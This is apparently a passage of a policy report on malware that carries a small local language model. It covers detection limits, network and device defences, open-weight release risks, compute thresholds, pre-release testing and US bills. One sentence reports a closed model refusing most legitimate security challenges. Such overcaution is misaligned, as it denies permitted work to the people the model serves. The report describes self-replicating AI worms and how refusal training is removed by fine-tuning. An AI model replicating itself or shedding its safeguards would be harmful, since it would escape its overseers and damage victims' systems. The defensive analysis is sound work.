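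Even a correct alert may get no response. Yang and colleagues followed security teams for four years and found that they received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about 2 to 13 a day, were associated with real attacks. EDR products also tend to split a long attack into separate alerts, one for each step, and a single step may not look serious enough to act on. Security teams might therefore overlook a worm that fails six times a day, even if it leaves plenty of evidence.

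This favours the sceptics less than O'Reilly's comparison might suggest. A company with good software, few false alarms and staff who follow up alerts has a strong chance of stopping a clumsy worm, but the chance is much lower at a company with the same software that can't keep up with its alerts. The public evidence doesn't show how common each kind of company is, and no study has measured whether a locally run model makes an intrusion easier or harder for either to detect.

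### Homes and cheap devices

Homes often have nobody to receive an alert. Many television boxes, cameras and routers have no security software and don't show how busy the processor is. If a television box became hot or started to stutter, its owner would probably restart it or blame the internet connection.

Internet providers can see some of the traffic that leaves a home. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Aisuru, a large botnet of hacked home devices, produced attack traffic of more than one terabit per second, which disrupted broadband networks and caused some router hardware to fail. Some of the largest providers then began to share lists of the servers that controlled the botnet. They were responding to enormous attacks rather than to signs of infection inside people's homes, and a model working on one device produces no comparable amount of traffic.

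Lists of control servers would also be less useful against the worm Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic describe, since it would have no central server. But a model split across several devices would need them to stay in contact, and a television box doesn't normally exchange data with 14 others.

Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), a security firm's summary of the study, suggests monitoring for such unexpected connections, as well as for large model transfers, newly installed software and long-running inference on consumer devices. It treats the slow set-up of a model on these devices as a significant advantage for defenders, but the delay helps only if someone is monitoring the device. Network operators are better placed to do that than householders. Red Code says operators could also set up honeypots (decoy devices that record attacks on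 them) and quarantine infected devices.

### Defences that don't depend on spotting the model

Most of the defences researchers recommend make it harder to break in, so they work whether or not anyone notices a model running. Patching is still the most basic defence. Guan and colleagues suggest that companies use AI to look for exploitable weaknesses in their own systems before an attacker does, and automate the checks that a patch works and is safe to install. They also recommend keeping fewer programs on each machine, since any program may contain a flaw.

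Companies will have to weigh the time these checks take against the speed of a worm, which left them a few days in the Toronto trials. According to Prinos and Brush, Microsoft advises customers to try out new Defender policies for 30 days before letting them block anything, because a badly chosen rule can stop legitimate software. That wait is sensible in normal times but much too long during an outbreak, so companies would do better to set up their main protections beforehand.

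Dividing a network limits how far a worm can spread from any one machine. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) includes a worked example that shows how much this can matter. The example concerns hijacked AI agents, not malware that carries a model, and its numbers are assumptions, but the arithmetic applies to any infection. It has two classes of agent. Each infected agent causes fewer than one new infection in its own class, so neither class could sustain the infection alone. Infections that pass back and forth between the classes raise the overall growth factor to 1.092 per round, so the infection spreads.

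Isolation and measures that stop the infection from persisting reduce the factor to 0.381. At that rate, 100 infected agents would lead to about 38 new infections in the next round, then 15, then 6, and the outbreak would die out after roughly 62 new infections. The Toronto worm's copies on weak devices needed stronger machines to run the model, so separating printers and cameras from computers with powerful GPUs could help more than one would expect from the number of connections blocked.

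Guan and colleagues also recommend zero-trust access, which checks the identity and permissions behind every request, even from inside the company's network. On a traditional network, a stolen password may open many machines because they accept requests from anyone already inside. A stolen login can still do harm under zero trust, but the checks can limit what it opens and record each attempt to use it. For household devices, the equivalent first step is for manufacturers to stop shipping them with open access or default passwords and to keep supplying security updates.

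An inventory of approved local models is the only measure here that targets the model itself. It would list the models and programs a company allows, including those that come with a browser, and record which computers they are allowed on and for what purpose. Canale and Soulis argue that a company can't manage AI tools it hasn't found. Their detector shows employees a notice about each agent it finds and asks them to acknowledge it. They designed the notice to inform people who had installed an agent without permission, but it could also prompt an employee who hadn't installed the agent to report it.

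## What does this mean for decisions to release open weights?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so it has to judge the risk before release. Small models get relatively little scrutiny. The main AI laws apply their strictest duties to models that took far more computing power to train, and in its detailed study of its own open-weight release, OpenAI tested the 120B model but not the 20B one.

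### What a developer gives up

A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, block requests, close accounts, fix a safeguard that someone has bypassed, or withdraw the model. UK AISI notes that publishing the weights permanently ends these options. The company can publish a safer version later, but the old one stays in circulation.

Hosting a model lets its developer withdraw it after release. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it temporarily disabled both models for all customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Nobody could do the same to a model that people have already downloaded. Small models are especially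 hard to withdraw because they are easy to keep and share, and a 9B model at 4 bits fits on a cheap memory stick.

Refusal training stays with the weights, but it is easy to undo. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI removed it from gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models. After some further training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and was about as capable as before. The original version refused nothing in the paper's hacking tests, but it often declined to extract sensitive files in the Ransomware 3.0 experiment, so its refusals seem to depend on how obviously harmful a request looks.

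### What one more release adds

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond that of models and tools already available. If attackers can already download ten good models, an eleventh of the same quality gives them very little. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging releases by marginal risk, but finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a new model with existing ones.

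How much risk a release adds depends on which existing models it is compared with. Suppose a developer releases a 9B model that is as good at hacking as GLM-5.2. Compared with the best open-weight models, it adds no new hacking ability, because anyone can already download GLM-5.2. But malware that has to run its own model would become much more capable, because the new model fits on an office laptop and GLM-5.2 doesn't. For this threat, the useful comparison is with models that run on the same machines.

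Small increases in risk can also add up. For example, a rule might allow a release if the model's success rate on an intrusion test is at most 2 percentage points above that of the best existing model of its size. Five successive releases could each pass and together raise the rate from 10% to 20%. Wallace and colleagues warn about this pattern and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

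A model's risk can also change after release, as people retrain it or build better harnesses. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore proposes deciding in advance what should trigger a new evaluation. A much better harness would be a sensible trigger, though by then the developer could only warn people.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) examines which attackers would have to wait if a developer kept its weights private. A state that can train its own model might hardly be delayed, while a small criminal group might have to wait for another developer to release one. Publishing the weights can therefore narrow the gap between rich and poor attackers while raising the total danger. How long the group waits depends on other developers, and many developers make small models.

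### Do existing rules reach small models?

The strictest rules mostly don't cover small models, because they apply above a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the model's provider then has to evaluate it and reduce the risks. California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

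Other American rules use a similar threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a federal draft largely follows recent state laws in defining a frontier model by 10²⁶ operations.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so a 30B model trained on that much text would need 6 × 30 billion × 36 trillion, or about 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The table applies the same calculation to other sizes.

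| Model | Estimated training compute | Share of the EU threshold | Share of California's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 4.3 × 10²³ | 4% | 0.4% |
| 9B | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 19% | 2% |
| 30B | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | 65% | 6.5% |
| 30B, using 3B per token | 6.5 × 10²³ | 6.5% | 0.65% |

A standard 30B model could cross the EU threshold if its developer trained it on about 56 trillion tokens or added a lot of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). To cross California's threshold, it would need about 560 trillion tokens, and even Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion parameters per token, would need about 160 trillion.

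Training compute is a reasonable guide to which models are the most capable overall, but a poor guide to which ones malware could carry, because smaller models take less compute to train and are easier to carry. It can also miss ability that a small model gains by distillation, or learning from another model's outputs. The definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as drafted in July, counts a model's original training and any later modification, but doesn't mention the compute that went into the other model.

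The FRONTIER draft addresses the kind of threat described here, but not from models small enough for the malware to carry. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that does more than $1 billion of damage. A worm on the scale of WannaCry that planned its own attacks would probably qualify. The draft also lists releasing weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment. However, these provisions apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The regulator could raise that threshold but not lower it, so the draft will exclude increasingly capable models as training becomes more efficient.

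The EU has more discretion. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and can consider the model's abilities and how widely it is used. Without a designation, the AI Act still requires developers of a 30B model to publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy, but it doesn't require them to test the model's hacking ability.

A lower threshold would apply to many more developers. If one H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the computing to train the 30B model in the table would cost about $9 million, and the 9B model less than $3 million. Many companies and universities could afford that. A rule based on models' tested abilities would burden fewer of them, but someone would first have to test the models.

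### How developers test a model before release

Developers have often tested open-weight models in the form they plan to release, by measuring how often the models refuse harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that one can't learn much from this about what an attacker could do after retraining the model. They therefore tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

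For hacking, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, then tested it on harder ones and on five simulated networks. The extra training made little difference. Scores on the professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. No version did better than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level for hacking. Other methods, including letting the model choose between several next steps, added no more than four percentage points.

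Most of the failures came from general weaknesses in the model, which managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought a well-funded attacker working offline might be able to make that many tries, but that the number would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

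The study contributed to OpenAI's decision to release both models. It is a much more serious test than counting refusals, and it supports the conclusion that gpt-oss added little to the hacking ability already available in August 2025. It is weaker evidence about how close the model was to being dangerous, because every model scored zero on the simulated networks without hints, and those scores can't distinguish a model that nearly succeeded from one that never came close.

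Guan and colleagues object that OpenAI's worst-case study, like others of its kind, assumes an attacker would get the most out of an open-weight model by retraining it. Their own worm used a model they hadn't retrained, and it worked because of the harness. They conclude that evaluators should always test a model together with a harness that brings out its abilities.

Wallace and colleagues listed their simple harness as a limitation and cited work in which more elaborate harnesses did better. The Toronto results make that limitation look more important than it did in 2025. But they don't show that OpenAI's conclusion was wrong, because the two teams used different networks and the Toronto worm could skip machines it couldn't break into.

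OpenAI tested the 120B model because it was the more capable of the two. That makes sense for estimating how much harm any attacker could do, since a reassuring result for the larger model probably covers the smaller one. But the test doesn't measure how well the 20B model works on a gaming PC with limited memory and time. A size-specific test would run each small model on the hardware it fits, with the best harness available, and compare it with earlier models of the same size. The testers would need to keep the harness private, since publishing it would help attackers.

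Government tests can come too late to affect a release. In July 2026, UK AISI planned to run its comparison tests on Kimi K3 after Moonshot had published the weights. Testing at that stage still helps defenders prepare.

### How much damage, and would a delay help?

The GovAI study by Halstead and Righetti is the most direct attempt to put numbers on these choices. Between July 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) about worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data on many machines. Each round had 17 to 21 respondents.

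Respondents had to imagine that AI had become good enough to help a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an "elite exploit" within three months. Such an exploit works without any action by the victim, gives the attacker a high level of control and affects software on more than 10 million machines. The model for this definition is EternalBlue, the exploit that WannaCry used. Unless told otherwise, respondents assumed that the AI had open weights and no safeguards.

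| Median estimate for 2026 | Without further AI progress | With AI that can help develop elite exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage: experts | About 12% | 41% |
| The same: superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms: experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same: superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The last two rows are probably too high. Halstead and Righetti themselves find the estimates without further AI progress implausible, because past worms imply an average of about $1 billion a year. They put more weight on other methods, including a risk model in which the first major worm alone adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. All these figures are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

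The survey then compared releasing the model openly with two alternatives. In one, the model stays on its developer's servers, with refusals and protection against attempts to bypass them. In the other, four large software companies and three vetted groups of security researchers get an unrestricted version four months before the developer publishes the weights. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both alternatives would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

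Their doubts were reasonable. They expected safeguards on a closed model to stop mainly less skilled attackers, and worried that more capable ones would steal the weights. Several thought four months was too little time for defenders to find and fix so many flaws, and some argued that publishing the weights afterwards would undo much of the benefit.

Under the closed option, respondents also had to assume that no open-weight model was meaningfully better than the best one available in August 2024. Open-weight models passed that level long ago. The survey therefore estimates the benefit of nobody publishing a stronger model, which is much larger than the benefit of one company withholding its own.

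The four-month option is closer to what a single developer could do. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that users of common software install 90% of patches within two weeks to three months. A four-month head start could therefore help a lot with flaws that defenders find early in that period. But defenders benefit more when developers use AI to check new software before they ship it, which might take 6 to 12 months to have much effect. UK AISI estimates that open models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, which gives defenders a similar, unplanned head start, provided they can use the best closed models.

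Respondents didn't expect AI to reach this level until around 2030, but they made their forecasts before Anthropic's Mythos model proved far better at developing exploits than its predecessors. Halstead and Righetti now find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as strong as Mythos and without safeguards would reach this level.

### Rare exploits or known weaknesses?

Halstead and Righetti treat elite exploits as the main bottleneck for a damaging worm. Guan and colleagues think known weaknesses are enough, because most real attacks rely on published flaws, missing patches and poor settings.

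Both can be right because they concern different kinds of worm. Halstead and Righetti studied worms with fixed instructions, which need an exceptional exploit to spread widely. The Toronto worm did not need one, but it spread much more slowly. Nobody has estimated how much damage such a worm would do in the real world.

This disagreement affects which releases deserve the most concern. If the main limit on attackers is a lack of elite exploits, the main danger comes from the strongest models, which are too large for ordinary devices. An attacker could use one on a rented server to develop an exploit, then put the exploit in a conventional worm that carries no model. If known vulnerabilities are enough, a much weaker model becomes a concern once it can exploit them reliably and fit on the machines it infects.

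Giving defenders access to a model before its weights are released lets them find unknown flaws and distribute patches before attackers learn about them. It helps much less with default passwords or servers that nobody has updated for two years, because defenders already know how to fix those problems and haven't done so.

For malware that carries its own model, the Toronto view seems the better guide. All the evidence from small models involves known weaknesses, and no published test suggests that a model of 30 billion parameters or fewer can develop an elite exploit. For the largest worms, the GovAI view is still more convincing.

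### The case for publishing weights

Open weights help defenders as well as attackers. A hospital or a bank can use an open-weight model to examine its own systems without sending confidential data to an AI company. Closed models can refuse legitimate security work because it looks like an attack, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with most of the challenges in *Beyond Success Rate*. Security researchers already have a tradition of publishing tools that attackers can also use, though they usually give a software company time to prepare a patch before they announce a flaw.

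Some research is impossible without the weights. UK AISI warns about the risks of open models but also uses them in its safety research. It also lists benefits for users, who can adapt an open-weight model to a particular job, pay only for the computing and rely on a version that its developer can't change or discontinue. Small models extend these benefits to people who have only a laptop and to places without reliable internet.

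Competition is another argument for releasing open weights. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, says open-weight models benefit industries across the economy, partly by lowering AI costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). If only a few companies offered capable models, customers would have less choice of prices and terms.

Companies on both sides of this argument have money at stake. Techdirt describes an open letter defending open weights that Nvidia organised in July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering limits on them. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run such models. OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence had attracted attention, and Anthropic, which hasn't released any open-weight models, didn't sign. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight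 to the evidence than to who signed the letter.

American supporters of open weights also worry about relying on China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* calls Chinese laboratories "the global default" and proposes a legal safe harbour for American developers who publish weights.

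This argument is stronger against a ban than against testing before release. If American companies stopped publishing small models, attackers could use Chinese ones. Many of the small models in the intrusion and copying experiments already came from Alibaba. A restriction in one country would therefore hurt its own researchers and businesses much more than it would hinder attackers. But a developer can test a model for a few weeks before publishing it without losing the market to competitors.

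### What each option could change

Developers and governments have several choices between publishing everything at once and publishing nothing. They act on different parts of the problem:

| Option | What it could change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release: host the model first, publish the weights later | Reveals some kinds of misuse while the developer can still respond | Ends when the weights come out |
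| Early access for defenders | Gets unknown flaws fixed before attackers can find them | Does little about weaknesses that people already neglect |
| Size-specific testing | Shows when a model that fits on ordinary devices becomes able to plan an intrusion | Reduces risk only if somebody acts on the result |
| Filtering the training data | Removes some dangerous knowledge from the weights | Others can supply the knowledge later |
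| Security rules for devices | Leaves fewer machines for any malware to infect | Takes years to reach devices already in use |

Staged release, in which a developer hosts a model before releasing its weights, would reveal less about self-contained malware than about ordinary misuse. Customers' use of the hosted model might reveal that it is unexpectedly good at hacking, but no one would be running it on an infected television box, so the developer would have to investigate that risk separately.

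*Who Does Withholding Delay?* suggests that early access should last until defenders have reached definite milestones, such as testing patches, protecting important systems and covering the open-source software that others depend on, rather than for a fixed number of months. It should also include help for organisations that couldn't otherwise get fixes out. Using milestones deals with the complaint that four months is too short, but a slow defender could hold up a release indefinitely, so a developer would probably still want a final date.

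Filtering training data looks more promising for biology than for hacking, and even in biology the results are mixed. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount in several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well in biology as they would expect from its general ability. Hacking knowledge is harder to separate from useful knowledge, because administrators and programmers need to understand the same systems. A harness can also supply missing knowledge, as the Toronto worm's harness did with flaws that became public after its model was trained.

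Device security is the only option in the table that doesn't depend on what model developers do. It helps protect against malware whether it uses a Chinese model, an American model, a model that is already public, or no model at all. Britain has banned universal default passwords on new consumer devices since April 2024. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to provide security updates for new products from December 2027. Neither law will do much to protect older devices, such as a television box that someone keeps for another ten years.

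For a small model released today, size-specific testing and device security seem the most worthwhile measures. Testing costs much less than training, and nobody can judge the other options well without knowing what small models can do. Device security rules are slow to take effect, but they protect people even if the tests miss something or a developer ignores them.

### Proposals in the United States

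Congress has several proposals for regulating advanced AI, but none was law as of 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models against government standards before the companies used or released them. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.
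- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Requiring approval before release suits open weights better than any rule that applies afterwards, because the developer can still decide not to release them. But these bills are about frontier models, and a 9B model could fall outside all three unless the final texts define that term by capability or let the regulator include smaller models. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory rules based on capability, with evaluations before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such rules could cover a small model if the evaluations tested for abilities that matter at that size.

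The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, and would require companies to build the means to do so, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A developer can switch off the copies it hosts, but not the ones on other people's computers. Applying the requirement to published weights could therefore amount to a ban on publishing them, while exempting them would mean the bill did nothing about malware that carries its own model.

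An earlier federal draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have blocked state rules on the development of frontier models, including release conditions, for three years. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the draft would also have supported maintainers of critical open-source software. That less prominent measure might do more about this kind of malware than the rules for frontier models, because a flaw in widely used software leaves machines open to attack whatever model the attacker has.

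Another bill would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). American lawmakers are therefore considering both stricter checks on the strongest models and more support for open ones. These aims are compatible if the support goes to models that have passed a suitable test. No such test is yet standard for models small enough to run on a laptop.
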